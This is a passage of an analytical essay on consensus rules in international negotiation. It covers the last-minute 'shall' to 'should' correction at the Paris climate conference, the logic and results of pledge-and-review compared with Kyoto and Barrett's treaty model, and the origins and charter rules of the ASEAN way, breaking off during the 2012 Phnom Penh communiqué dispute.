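The American delegation could not accept this. President Obama intended to join the agreement on his own authority. The law professor Marty Lederman explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* (2015) that American officials apparently thought a binding target would need approval from two thirds of the Senate or from majorities in both houses of Congress. Republicans controlled both houses and would not give it. Friedman adds that the wording would also have restored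 the strict division between rich and poor countries that Washington had worked to remove. The secretary of state, John Kerry, told the French that the United States would not support the agreement unless the word changed.

Fabius could not easily reopen the article because India also wanted late changes, and African governments wanted the agreement to recognise their continent's vulnerability. Other regions might then have demanded the same recognition. Delegates waited in the hall from 5.30 p.m. while negotiators conferred in huddles on the floor, including one between Fabius, Kerry and the Chinese negotiator Xie Zhenhua. Shortly after 7 p.m. a secretariat official read out a list of technical corrections to the text, including the change from "shall" to "should", and nobody objected.

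Kerry said that every previous draft had different wording and that somebody had simply made a mistake. But Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, the lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said "Nobody's buying that" in Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*. Raman and Chiew's *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'* gives the account of Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries. He said that the presidency had read the article aloud to the group that morning with "shall" in it, while showing them how the text met some of their demands, and that the group had accepted it. When European delegates later asked them to agree to "should", they replied that the Americans ought to raise the matter from the floor.

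Participants still disagree about whether the original wording was a mistake, as Jepsen, Lundgren and colleagues point out in *Negotiating the Paris Agreement*. The fact that the wording was new does not prove that it was, since a final compromise usually contains new phrases. Nijar's story does not rule out a mistake, because the presidency could have read out an error without noticing it. Either way, the correction changed the legal effect of the sentence. Calling it technical allowed the presidency to make one substantive change without inviting others.

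The committee closed at 7.25 p.m., the COP plenary opened immediately, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted at 7.26. Nicaragua's minister, Paul Oquist, had raised his country's flag before the committee closed, and Nijar said the Nicaraguans were also shouting to be heard. Fabius did not call on them.

Brun writes that Nicaragua objected to the agreement, but Oquist's own description is closer to standing aside. He said afterwards that he had not intended to block it, but to suggest improvements and explain why Nicaragua could not support the consensus. Among other things, he opposed the clause ruling out compensation for climate damage. Fabius replied that the statement would go into the report of the meeting. If Oquist meant what he said, letting him speak would probably not have stopped the agreement, but it might have encouraged other unhappy delegations to ask for changes. The United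 States, by contrast, got its change without asking for it in public. Steinberg's argument that powerful governments shape a consensus before anyone calls for objections fits the events of that evening rather well.

### Did the method make the difference?

In Warsaw in 2013, governments had agreed that each country would set its own contribution. By the time the Paris conference opened, 186 of the 196 parties had filed theirs, about twice as many as had made pledges around the Copenhagen and Cancún conferences. Negotiators in Paris therefore didn't have to persuade China or India to accept a target set by others, which removed probably the most likely reason for a large country to block the agreement.

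The United States and China had also come closer together. Brun considers the understanding their presidents reached at summits in 2014 and 2015 "crucially important". Their 2014 announcement qualified the principle that countries have different responsibilities with a phrase about "different national circumstances". The Lima conference took up the phrase that year, and the Paris Agreement repeats it. The two governments had therefore agreed on wording for the division between rich and poor countries before Fabius appointed anyone to negotiate the issue.

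The effect of fear of another Copenhagen is harder to measure. Brun recalls a "now or never" feeling and says that delegates compromise more readily near a deadline because nobody wants to be blamed for failure. That probably helps to explain why the Like-Minded Developing Countries did not object to the word "should". But every conference has a deadline, and delegates had been just as anxious to avoid failure in Cancún, where Bolivia objected anyway.

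The French method still mattered. The pledges and the American-Chinese understanding were already in place on 5 December, when the draft was still full of brackets. Governments might have reached some agreement without Fabius, but it would probably have been weaker. Several large developing countries wanted a short text with little guidance on future pledges, and the most ambitious temperature option nearly disappeared in the second week. Brun took part in a forecasting study before the conference, and his predictions turned out to be on the low side. He already knew about the pledges and the summits, so something that happened later must have surprised him. But this is only one negotiator's forecast, and he had good reason to praise a presidency he had worked with closely.

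Researchers have not settled on a single cause. In *Making the Paris Agreement*, Allan, Roger and colleagues note that others' explanations include great-power politics, leadership, learning and careful management. They put more weight on the agreement's design, since governments might have rejected different provisions. The effects of good chairing and good design are hard to separate, because ministers learned in the indabas which provisions the others would accept.

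Later conferences suggest that parts of the method do not work well on their own. In Belém, the Brazilian presidency produced a late list of adaptation indicators, the kind of surprise Fabius had avoided. In Antalya, Kurum said he had consulted countries individually, as Fabius had, but he still had to find wording on fossil fuels that both the EU and Saudi Arabia would accept. No earlier conference had settled that wording.

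## Did consensus produce the Paris system of national pledges?

The Paris Agreement is the best-known example of pledge and review, a treaty design in which each state sets its own target and reports on its progress. The consensus rule probably contributed to this design, because any government could have blocked a target that others imposed on it. But governments had adopted binding targets under the same rule in Kyoto in 1997, and a state that loses a vote on a treaty can still refuse to ratify it.

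### What the agreement requires

Under Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, the parties aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Article 4, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015), requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain a "nationally determined contribution", usually an emissions target with some measures for reaching it. Each party chooses the type of target, the base year and the number, and no article divides the necessary cuts among countries.

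The binding duties are mostly procedural. A party must submit a new contribution every five years, explain it clearly, and pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it, but it is not obliged to succeed. Under the agreement, each new contribution "will" go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Lawyers generally read "will" as a strong expectation, weaker than the "shall" that American officials objected to in Paris. Each government decides for itself how much ambition is possible.

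The review comes in Articles 13 to 15. Each party must regularly report its emissions and its progress towards its contribution, normally every two years. Experts check the reports and other governments can ask questions, but the experts may not judge whether a target is adequate. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties also hold a "global stocktake" of their collective progress, which is supposed to inform the next contributions. (The first stocktake produced the language on fossil fuels that governments were still fighting over in Antalya.)

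A committee of 12 experts promotes compliance. It can act on its own initiative if a party submits no contribution, but it cannot examine the content of a contribution or punish anyone. If the committee fails to reach consensus, it can decide by a three-quarters majority vote, an option the parties have never given themselves for ordinary decisions.

Under Article 21, the Paris Agreement could take effect only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of global emissions, had ratified it. They did so within ten months of its adoption, and the agreement took effect on 4 November 2016. A party can now leave on a year's notice.

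### Why a veto favours pledges

The Paris design let each government write its own target and did not require consensus approval of the individual targets. In the 2015 decision that adopted the agreement, available on the UNFCCC's website, the parties merely welcomed the contributions that governments had already submitted and asked the rest to send theirs. If the conference had needed to approve each one, a dispute over China's or Saudi Arabia's target could have held up the whole treaty.

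The parties acknowledged in the same decision that their first contributions would leave annual emissions at about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, well above the roughly 40 billion needed for a path to 2°C.

Suppose five states would accept emission cuts of at most 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 units. If a treaty must set the same binding cut for all five, and any of them can block it, the cut cannot exceed 5 units each, or 25 in total. If the states choose their own cuts, the total could reach 105.

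The states might pledge much less than they would accept. If they pledged less than about 24% of the 105 they would accept, they would achieve less than the uniform treaty's 25, even if every state kept its word. Broken promises could also bring the total below 25. If the states pledged 40% of what they would accept and delivered half of that, the total would be 21.

The comparison is a little unfair to binding treaties. A treaty could bind the first state to cut 5 units, the second 10 and so on, which would also total 105 and give no state a reason to object. States might accept less if missing a target broke the law, but even if they halved their limits, they would still cut 52.5 units. So a consensus rule makes it hard to agree on an ambitious uniform target, but it does not rule out binding targets that differ from country to country.

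### The Kyoto comparison

The Kyoto Protocol had such targets. Governments adopted it by consensus in December 1997, and industrialised countries agreed to limit their emissions in 2008–2012 to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels. The European Community would cut by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Australia could emit 8% more. Developing countries had no targets, so China and India did not need to block the protocol to avoid them.

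By 2015 developing countries produced well over half of the world's emissions, so a treaty that exempted them would have achieved much less. China and India were no more willing to accept targets set by others than they had been in 1997. Pledge and review was an obvious way to include them. Japan had proposed it in 1991, during the negotiations on the climate convention, but governments did not adopt it then. They worked by consensus in 1991, 1997 and 2015, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why the idea failed at first and succeeded later.

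American politics is a strong rival explanation. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration accepted a target in Kyoto anyway but never asked the Senate to approve the protocol, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. In Paris, the Obama administration needed an agreement it could join without Senate approval, which would have ruled out binding targets even under majority voting.

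No voting rule at a conference can bind a state that declines to ratify. If the parties had adopted the two-thirds voting rule in 1995, 132 of them could have used it in 2015 to pass a treaty with binding targets for everyone. But China, the United States, Russia and India could have declined to ratify it. These four countries produced about half of world emissions, according to the figures that the parties used for the Paris Agreement, so the others could not have reached the 55% needed for entry into force. They could have set a lower threshold, but the treaty would then have covered only about half of world emissions.

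To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the WTO. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

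Tuvalu can object at a conference just as China can, but its refusal to ratify a treaty would matter far less than China's. Many small island states wanted binding cuts in the Paris Agreement and could have used their conference veto to hold out for them. They accepted pledges instead, presumably because a strict treaty without the largest emitters would have been worth little to them. The freedom not to ratify therefore explains the lack of binding targets better than the consensus rule does.

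Consensus probably mattered more for the weakness of the review of pledges. The parties could settle many of the review's details in ordinary conference decisions, which need no ratification, so governments that disliked them had to block them during the negotiations. Before the Lima conference in 2014, the EU and small island states wanted governments to examine one another's pledges ahead of Paris. China and other developing countries resisted, and the secretariat only added up the pledges. A vote might have saved the proposal, although it had many opponents.

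One of the two officials who co-chaired the talks from 2013 writes in IIED (2021) that nationally determined contributions would not have become a reality if the co-chairs had not been bold enough to table a decision in Warsaw. This is plausible for the wording and the timing, but governments had already been making voluntary pledges since Copenhagen. The former co-chair also acknowledges that parties can flatly reject whatever a chair proposes.

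### Broad but shallow

The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that the main obstacle to a climate treaty is enforcement. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he points out that no world government can make a state join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be one that its members would rather keep than leave.

A simplified version of his model has five identical states. Cutting emissions costs a state 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the five, including itself. If all five cut, each is 2.5 better off. But a state that leaves gains 4, because it benefits from the other four's cuts without making its own. The others cannot credibly threaten to stop cutting, since they still gain 1.5 each by continuing. A second state can leave for the same reason, and the remaining three still gain 0.5 each.

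The treaty becomes stable with three members. If one left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing to cut emissions, so they would stop, and the leaver would end up with nothing instead of 0.5. Three states therefore cut emissions and two benefit without cutting, although the five would have done better as a group if all of them had cut.

Barrett concludes that negotiators often have to choose between a treaty that is "broad but shallow" and one that is "narrow but deep". To keep everyone in, members must be willing to punish a country that leaves, usually by relaxing their own emissions cuts. Doing so also harms the remaining members, especially if the treaty was achieving a lot, so a threat to abandon an ambitious treaty is hard to believe. He makes a similar criticism of Kyoto. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the difference in the next period, with a 30%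 penalty, but it could refuse a new target or withdraw. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011.

The same choice arises in the earlier example of five different states if those that dislike a uniform cut stay out instead of blocking it.

| Uniform cut | States that would accept it | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 |
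| 30 | 2 | 60 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 |

A treaty of two or three states could cut emissions by more than twice as much as a treaty of all five. To match the smaller treaty through free pledges, the five would have to pledge and deliver 57% of the cuts they would accept. However, the table overstates what small treaties could achieve, because it assumes that members do not mind the others staying out, and governments that compete for the same industries usually do mind.

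Michael Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that the conflict between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must do the same thing. If commitments can differ, a reluctant state can join without weakening the others' commitments. In the example, including the most reluctant state lowers the uniform cut from 10 to 5 but adds as much as 5 units to the pledges. This is a good argument for tailored commitments, though it applies to Kyoto's targets as much as to pledges.

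The strongest case against free pledges is that they don't let a state make its effort depend on what others do. In *Price carbon — I will if you will* (2015), David MacKay, Peter Cramton and colleagues called for countries to negotiate a common carbon price. In Barrett's model, a state that decides only for itself would lose 2.5 and gain 1 by cutting emissions, so it pledges nothing. If its choice applied to all five states, it would lose 2.5 and gain 5, so it would choose to cut. What a state will accept therefore depends on the kind of deal, and the limits of 5 to 40 units might be higher under a common commitment. But governments would still have to agree on the price and how to enforce it, and a state could still stay out.

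Supporters of the Paris design hope that public reviews will embarrass governments into doing more. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) tested this in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, using a laboratory game in which groups tried to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Reviewing each other's pledges led players to promise more but did little to increase what they paid. The game left out voters, courts and campaigners, who might make a government keep its pledge, so the result applies more to pressure between governments than to the agreement as a whole.

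### What the pledges have achieved

Governments have been slow to perform even their binding duties. New contributions were due in 2025, but only 64 parties had submitted or announced theirs by that September, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. Only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their targets for 2030. Most governments do file eventually, and by 9 November 2026 the number of parties with new contributions had risen to 163, according to UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), an early version of the failed Antalya cover decision.

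Many of the pledges require little of the governments that made them, and a pledge to do less than a country already expects to do does not add to total emissions cuts. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) reports that Russia's and Türkiye's latest pledges appear weaker than their existing policies, and analysts consider China's promise to cut emissions by at least 7% by 2035 easy to keep.

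The UN climate secretariat's latest synthesis, published on 27 October 2026, covers 127 pledges from 154 parties (the EU and its members share one) that account for 71% of global emissions. If governments carry out these plans, emissions will fall by 6% from 2019 levels by 2035, or by 9% if they also meet their conditional targets, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60%, and staying below 2°C would take 37%. These figures compare the pledges with what the climate requires, not with what governments would have accepted. Nobody can observe the latter, so we can't tell whether the pledges are above or below the real equivalent of the example's 24% line.

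The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates every year how much warming the pledges would allow by 2100. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports its 2026 figures, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives those for the two previous years. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) contains a separate estimate by a research group.

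| Estimate | Warming under current policies | Warming if governments keep their pledges for 2030 and 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| UNEP, October 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.6°C |

Both 2026 estimates fall to 2.1°C if governments also meet their long-term promises, mostly to reach net zero emissions around mid-century. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports that the synthesis gives a range of 1.7–2.3°C on similar assumptions. Much of the pledges' apparent value therefore depends on promises that come due after today's leaders have left office.

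The outlook under governments' pledges worsened between 2025 and 2026 because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP revised its estimates of past emissions. New pledges made a negligible difference, according to Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026). The gap between policies and pledges narrowed, but mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

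How much the outlook has improved since 2015 depends heavily on which forecasts are compared. The Antalya text claimed that expected warming had fallen from more than 4°C, "according to some projections", to about 2.6°C. This compares some of the highest forecasts from before Paris with a future in which every government keeps its promises. Climate Action Tracker's own estimates in December 2015 were 3.6°C under the policies of the time and 2.7°C with the pledges. Since then, its outlook for policies has improved by almost a degree, while its outlook for pledges has barely changed. Governments have roughly caught up with what they promised in Paris without promising much more. The comparison is approximate because methods have changed. Climate Action Tracker considers that overall progress stalled five years ago.

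Emissions have also grown more slowly, by 0.8% a year over the past decade compared with 1.7% a year before that. Over the decade, 63 countries cut their annual emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the Paris Agreement. Solar power has spread seven times faster than expected a decade ago, according to the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, quoted in Hindustan Times. Governments' climate policies helped make it cheap, but some of the most important, such as Germany's subsidies, were in place long before 2015. The agreement may have encouraged more such policies by persuading investors that governments were serious, but countries would want cheap solar power even without a treaty.

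The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026, is the clearest example of how little a pledge binds a government. The Biden administration had promised to cut emissions by at least 61% from 2005 levels by 2035, and they had fallen by 17% when President Trump abandoned the target. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming. A binding target would probably not have prevented this, since the Senate would probably never have approved one, and Canada left the Kyoto Protocol despite having a binding target.

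## What is the ASEAN way?

The ASEAN way is the practice of quiet consultation, consensus and non-interference that Southeast Asian governments follow in dealing with one another. Yukawa, in *Analyzing the Institutional and Normative Architecture of ASEAN*, points out that no official agreement uses the phrase and that scholars have never agreed on a strict definition. Yukawa broadly defines it as a set of unwritten norms. Some, such as sovereign equality and the peaceful settlement of disputes, come from the UN Charter. Others are procedural, mainly reaching agreement through discussion and avoiding confrontation.

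ASEAN members try to deal with objections before their ministers meet, so the ministers may never consider a proposal that still has determined opponents. At the WTO and the climate conferences, by contrast, governments often argue over a text in front of each other until the last night.

### Musyawarah and mufakat

Many accounts trace the practice to village councils in Java. In Indonesian and Malay, *musyawarah* means deliberation or consultation, and *mufakat* means the resulting agreement. In the usual description, villagers deciding how to share irrigation water, for example, talk it through without voting, so nobody is publicly outvoted. The headman listens, makes gentle suggestions and waits until nobody is still resisting, then sums up the discussion in words everyone can accept.

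Kawamura (2011) argues in *Consensus and Democracy in Indonesia* that Indonesia's national parliament still makes decisions by consensus, which gives large and small parties an equal chance to express their interests. But people with an equal chance to speak can still have unequal influence. At a forum described in UGM's *Local traditions highlighted as building blocks for modern democracy*, the Indonesian scholar Pujo Semedi pointed to hierarchy and the influence of the nobility in Javanese deliberation. A villager who rents land from the headman's family, for example, has good reason to accept the headman's summary of the discussion.

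According to diplomats, the country that chairs ASEAN for the year privately asks the other members what they could accept. Officials then rewrite or remove the passages that any member dislikes. At the meeting, ministers avoid criticising each other publicly or forcing a colleague to say no. They postpone whatever they cannot agree on, sometimes for years. In November 2026, for example, the Philippine foreign secretary announced provisional agreement with China on about 80% of a code of conduct for the South China Sea and left the rest to Singapore, the next chair, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN reports 80% progress on SCS CoC, maintains Myanmar stance* (2026).

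ASEAN members expect a government that dislikes a proposal to stay silent if the proposal doesn't affect its basic interests. Scholars call this "flexible consensus". Suppose ten members want a joint naval exercise and Laos, which has no coast, thinks it is a waste of money. Laos would normally keep quiet. If the plan also stationed foreign troops in Laos, the Laotian government could object and would expect the others to drop the idea. Flexible consensus resembles the proposal that dissenters in the climate talks should stand aside unless their objection is serious, but ASEAN members have long worked this way. It has the same weakness, since each government decides for itself what its basic interests are.

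### Village custom or a lesson of war?

Nagara writes in *ASEAN way of consensual decision-making* that consultation and consensus are traditional norms in the coastal states of Southeast Asia and evolved into the ASEAN way. Loke (2005) observes in *The 'ASEAN Way'* that the association credits its success to these norms, and that its officials see them as reflecting a common cultural approach to security. *ASEAN at 50*, an anniversary collection from the regional research institute ERIA, includes an essay on ASEAN consensus as the "intangible heritage" of the region's diplomacy.

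The other account starts in 1963, when Malaya joined with Singapore and two British territories on Borneo to form Malaysia. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, opposed this and waged a low-level war, known as Confrontation, in which Indonesian forces raided Malaysian territory. The Philippines claimed one of the Borneo territories and broke off relations with Malaysia. General Suharto took power from Sukarno in March 1966 and ended Confrontation that August. A year later, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN.

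Most of ASEAN's founding governments were new and had rebels at home, and they had just seen what a hostile neighbour could do. Each wanted an assurance that the others would leave it alone. Under majority voting, four members could have approved interference in the fifth's affairs. Consensus and non-interference protected each government from the rest, which mattered most to Indonesia's smaller neighbours.

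An earlier experiment favours the second account. In August 1963 the leaders of Indonesia, Malaya and the Philippines met in Manila and agreed to hold regular consultations, which they called a musyawarah. Sukarno had been promoting musyawarah at home as a better method than majority rule. The arrangement collapsed within weeks, when Malaysia came into being. Village customs cannot have changed much between 1963 and 1967, but by 1967 Indonesia had a new government that wanted peace with its neighbours.

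The founding documents also fit this account. In the short Bangkok Declaration of 1967, five ministers promised economic and cultural cooperation and said they were determined to protect their countries from external interference. They arranged a yearly meeting of foreign ministers but did not specify how the ministers would make decisions.

The 1976 Treaty of Amity and Cooperation, signed in Bali at ASEAN's first summit, required members to stay out of each other's internal affairs, renounce force and settle disputes peacefully. It also provided for a High Council of ministers that could recommend mediation, but only if all parties to the dispute agreed to involve it. Yukawa dates most of ASEAN's norms to the decade that ended with this treaty, and notes that consultation and consensus became the official basis of decisions only with the charter, which took effect in 2008. ASEAN therefore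 had no general written rule on consensus for about forty years. That is only weak evidence against a cultural origin, because people don't usually write down their customs. The governments did, however, repeatedly put in writing that they wanted no interference in their internal affairs.

The political scientist Amitav Acharya is the best-known scholar of the ASEAN way. His early work is more sceptical of it than his critics imply when they treat him as its advocate. In *Multilateralism*, Acharya (1997) emphasises process, arguing that Asian governments cared more about a comfortable way of dealing with each other than about the substance of their meetings. But he also points out that Southeast Asian governments were mainly concerned with internal threats after independence, which supports the security account. He concluded that the method depended on personal ties among ASEAN's leaders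 and would not transfer well to the wider Asia-Pacific region, where he thought appeals to a special regional way might "rationalize the obstacles to multilateralism".

Acharya later combined the two accounts in a theory of "localization", in which local leaders adapt foreign ideas to fit beliefs they already have. Ruland, in *Constructing Regionalism Domestically*, applies it to Indonesians who took up European ideas of regional integration after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 and blended them with older local views. One could explain the ASEAN way similarly. The founders took sovereign equality and non-interference from the UN Charter and drew on village custom for a familiar vocabulary and manners to go with these principles.

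Yukawa criticises the whole literature for treating ASEAN's rules as unique. The African, South Asian and Arab regional organisations also adopted non-interference, and most international organisations use consensus, especially on security. Village councils that talk until they agree are not unique to Southeast Asia either, since South Africa has the indaba. Yukawa adds that scholars confuse the claim that governments follow the rules because they find them useful with the claim that governments have come to think the rules are right. These claims are hard to tell apart as long as governments give up little by following the rules.

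The security account is the better explanation of why governments chose consensus. Culture probably explains more about how they behave in the room.

### What the charter says

The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) covers decision-making in six short paragraphs across Articles 20 and 21.

Article 20(1) of the ASEAN Charter makes consultation and consensus the "basic principle" of decision-making but does not define consensus. According to The Jakarta Post's *Is consensus equal to unanimity* (2016), all members must agree on any given wording, which comes close to unanimity. Diplomats who expect a reluctant member to stay silent are using a looser standard.

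Under Article 20(2) of the ASEAN Charter, if members cannot reach consensus, the summit of leaders "may decide how a specific decision can be made". The leaders could hold a vote or leave the matter to a few ministers, but the charter does not say how they would agree to do so. The natural reading is that the consensus rule in paragraph 1 still applies, so a government that is blocking a decision can also block the switch to voting. A chair could argue that this would defeat the purpose of paragraph 2, which exists for cases where consensus has failed. But the paragraph would still have some use, because a government might be willing to lose a vote on something it could not be seen to accept. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking ASEAN Values*, an opinion article that urges leaders to use the paragraph, says they have never formally done so.

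In 2006 an advisory group of senior statesmen recommended a clearer rule for the ASEAN charter, under which members would vote on matters outside security and foreign policy if consensus failed. Governments left this rule out of the charter.

Article 20(3) of the ASEAN Charter preserves the decision rules in other ASEAN treaties. The 1995 treaty that bans nuclear weapons from the region, for example, lets its commission decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. ASEAN members have therefore accepted voting in at least one security treaty, although they largely agreed on its subject.

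Article 20(4) refers any "serious breach of the Charter or noncompliance" to the summit for decision. The charter lists no penalties, such as suspension or expulsion, and does not exclude the accused government from the decision. If the leaders decide by consensus, that government can veto any action against itself. Under Articles 26 and 27, unresolved disputes also go to the summit, and so can complaints that a member has ignored the outcome of a dispute. In practice, leaders have found some flexibility, for example by restricting Myanmar's representation at high-level meetings.

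Article 21(1) lets each of ASEAN's three ministerial councils write its own rules of procedure. The councils cover political and security affairs, economic affairs, and social and cultural affairs.

Article 21(2) permits "ASEAN minus X", a formula that lets some members start an economic commitment before the others. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, gave an early version of the reasoning. He argued that a member that is not ready for a scheme has no need to veto it if the scheme does not harm that member and the member can join later.

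The charter's version is much narrower than the name suggests. It covers only economic commitments, so members could not rely on it for sanctions or a joint position on a security dispute. Members must first agree on a commitment, and can then use the formula to carry it out only "where there is a consensus to do so". Suppose nine members are ready to open their markets for a service and two are not. The nine can start if the two are content to wait, but if one of the two fears losing business to the nine, it can object to using the formula.

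### The Cebu Protocol

The leaders amended the charter for the first time on 8 May 2026, at their summit in the Philippine city of Cebu, but left Articles 20 and 21 unchanged. ASEAN's *Cebu Protocol to Amend the Charter* (2026) adds Timor-Leste to Article 4 as the eleventh member and replaces the annexes that show the flag and emblem. *ASEAN rewrites charter for first time in nearly 20 years* (Esguerra, 2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines called the amendment a significant milestone for institutional reform, a generous description of such minor changes.

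Amending the ASEAN Charter requires every government's active approval. Under Article 48, the foreign ministers and then the leaders must agree to an amendment by consensus, and every member must also ratify it. A government can let an amendment pass the first two stages by staying silent, but it blocks the amendment if it doesn't ratify. Changes to the WTO's decision rules can be blocked in much the same way.

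The protocol takes effect 30 days after the last member deposits its ratification. Timor-Leste's parliament approved it in July, according to the country's official gazette, Jornal da República (2026). On 28 August, a record kept by the Centre for International Law listed no ratification dates for any member. The delay does little harm, because Timor-Leste had already joined through a separate accession. It is due to chair ASEAN in 2029 (Thai PBS World, *Timor-Leste to chair ASEAN in 2029*).

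A change to Article 20 would have to follow the same procedure, so a government that expects to lose votes could block the introduction of voting by not ratifying the change. In August, three months after the summit, Khalik (2026) argued in *Why ASEAN Charter needs urgent reform* that the time had come for "realistic yet necessary change".

### Does the practice deserve the credit?

Supporters credit the ASEAN way primarily with keeping the peace. The chair's statement from the Cebu summit (ASEAN, 2026) refers to the association's "strengths in the peaceful conduct of relations among states". The five founders have not fought a war with each other since 1967, which few people would have predicted during Confrontation.

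How impressive the long peace is depends on how likely war was. Five countries make ten pairs, which gives 590 pair-years between 1967 and 2026. If each pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year, the chance of no war would be about 55%, and the peace would need no special explanation. With a risk of 1 in 200, it would be about 5%. Confrontation suggests that the risk was high in the early 1960s, but it had probably dropped by the time ASEAN was founded. Suharto wanted foreign investment, and the founding governments all feared communism and had armies busy with rebels at home.

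The practice may still have helped. Ministers who meet several times a year can clear up misunderstandings, and a government has one less reason to fight its neighbours if it trusts them not to arm its rebels. However, members have never convened the High Council they created in 1976 to handle disputes. Indonesia and Malaysia had a dispute over two islands, and Malaysia and Singapore had a similar one. The ASEAN way kept both quiet, but the governments took them to the International Court of Justice to be settled.

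Yukawa's comparison with West Africa makes it harder to credit ASEAN's rules alone. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, had similar rules on sovereignty, and its members agreed in 1978 not to attack each other. One scholar called the region a "zone of peace". Yet the organisation later adopted very different rules, and in 1990 several members sent troops into Liberia's civil war. Yukawa therefore wants researchers to ask what allowed the rules to survive in Southeast Asia. One possible answer is that most ASEAN governments controlled their own territory well enough for their neighbours to leave them alone.

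The peace has also had serious exceptions. Thailand, a founding member, and Cambodia, a member since 1999, fought across their border in July 2025 and again in December. Dozens of people died and hundreds of thousands fled. Malaysia, as ASEAN's chair, hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire in July, although President Trump was also threatening both countries' trade with the United States. Border tensions were still a concern at ASEAN's May 2026 summit, according to VCCI's *ASEAN leaders chart course for a more resilient region at 48th summit*.

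The case is stronger for enlargement. Communist Vietnam joined in 1995, although ASEAN had opposed its occupation of Cambodia in the 1980s and Thailand had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War. Vietnam's leaders could join former opponents without much risk because the other members could not outvote them or demand changes to their political system. They probably would not have accepted majority voting on foreign policy. They also had other reasons to join, including the loss of Soviet support and a wish for trade and investment. Consensus can also slow enlargement, because existing members use it to admit new ones. Timor-Leste applied in 2011 and was admitted 14 years later.

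ASEAN also brings rival powers together, a role officials call "centrality". In 1994 it started a regional security forum that included the United States, China, Japan and Russia, and the Philippines expected American, Chinese and Japanese representatives at its November 2026 meetings, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Caps Cebu Summit With Unity Call Amid Global Uncertainty* (2026). A simple explanation for this role is that neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a forum run by the other, and ASEAN is too weak to threaten either. Consensus also makes attendance safe, because no visiting power needs to fear that ASEAN will organise a majority against it, but a small organisation that voted might have been just as acceptable a host if it did not vote on its guests' affairs.

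Critics accept some of these achievements but object to the drawbacks. Arisanto argues in *Revisiting ASEAN* that the rules governments designed to keep the region stable now limit how ASEAN can respond to crises inside member states. The founders would probably have considered that limit an advantage, since most of them faced a crisis at home and did not want their neighbours to intervene.

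## What happens when ASEAN members cannot agree?

The chair usually deals with disagreements before the ministers meet, so outsiders never learn of them. Two disputes have been too big to handle this way. Members' failure to agree on China's claims in the South China Sea has repeatedly kept ASEAN quiet on the issue. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the other members used a lack of consensus as grounds for excluding the country's military leader from their summits.

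### Phnom Penh, July 2012

ASEAN's foreign ministers had ended every annual meeting since 1967 with a joint communiqué, a long summary of what they had discussed and agreed. Their July 2012 meeting in Phnom Penh, chaired by Cambodia, was the first to end without one.

China claims almost all of the South China Sea, including waters and islands that Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam also claim. That spring, Chinese and Philippine vessels had confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. A Chinese state company had also invited bids for nine oil and gas blocks in what Vietnam considers its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing and drilling. The Philippines and Vietnam wanted the communiqué to mention these events.

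Cambodia's foreign minister, Hor Namhong, asked the ministers of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to write the draft. Most of the argument was about paragraph 16 of 132, which said the ministers had discussed "the situation in the affected Shoal / disputed area" and events in exclusive economic zones, and called on everyone to respect the law of the sea. The paragraph did not mention China or say who owned the shoal.

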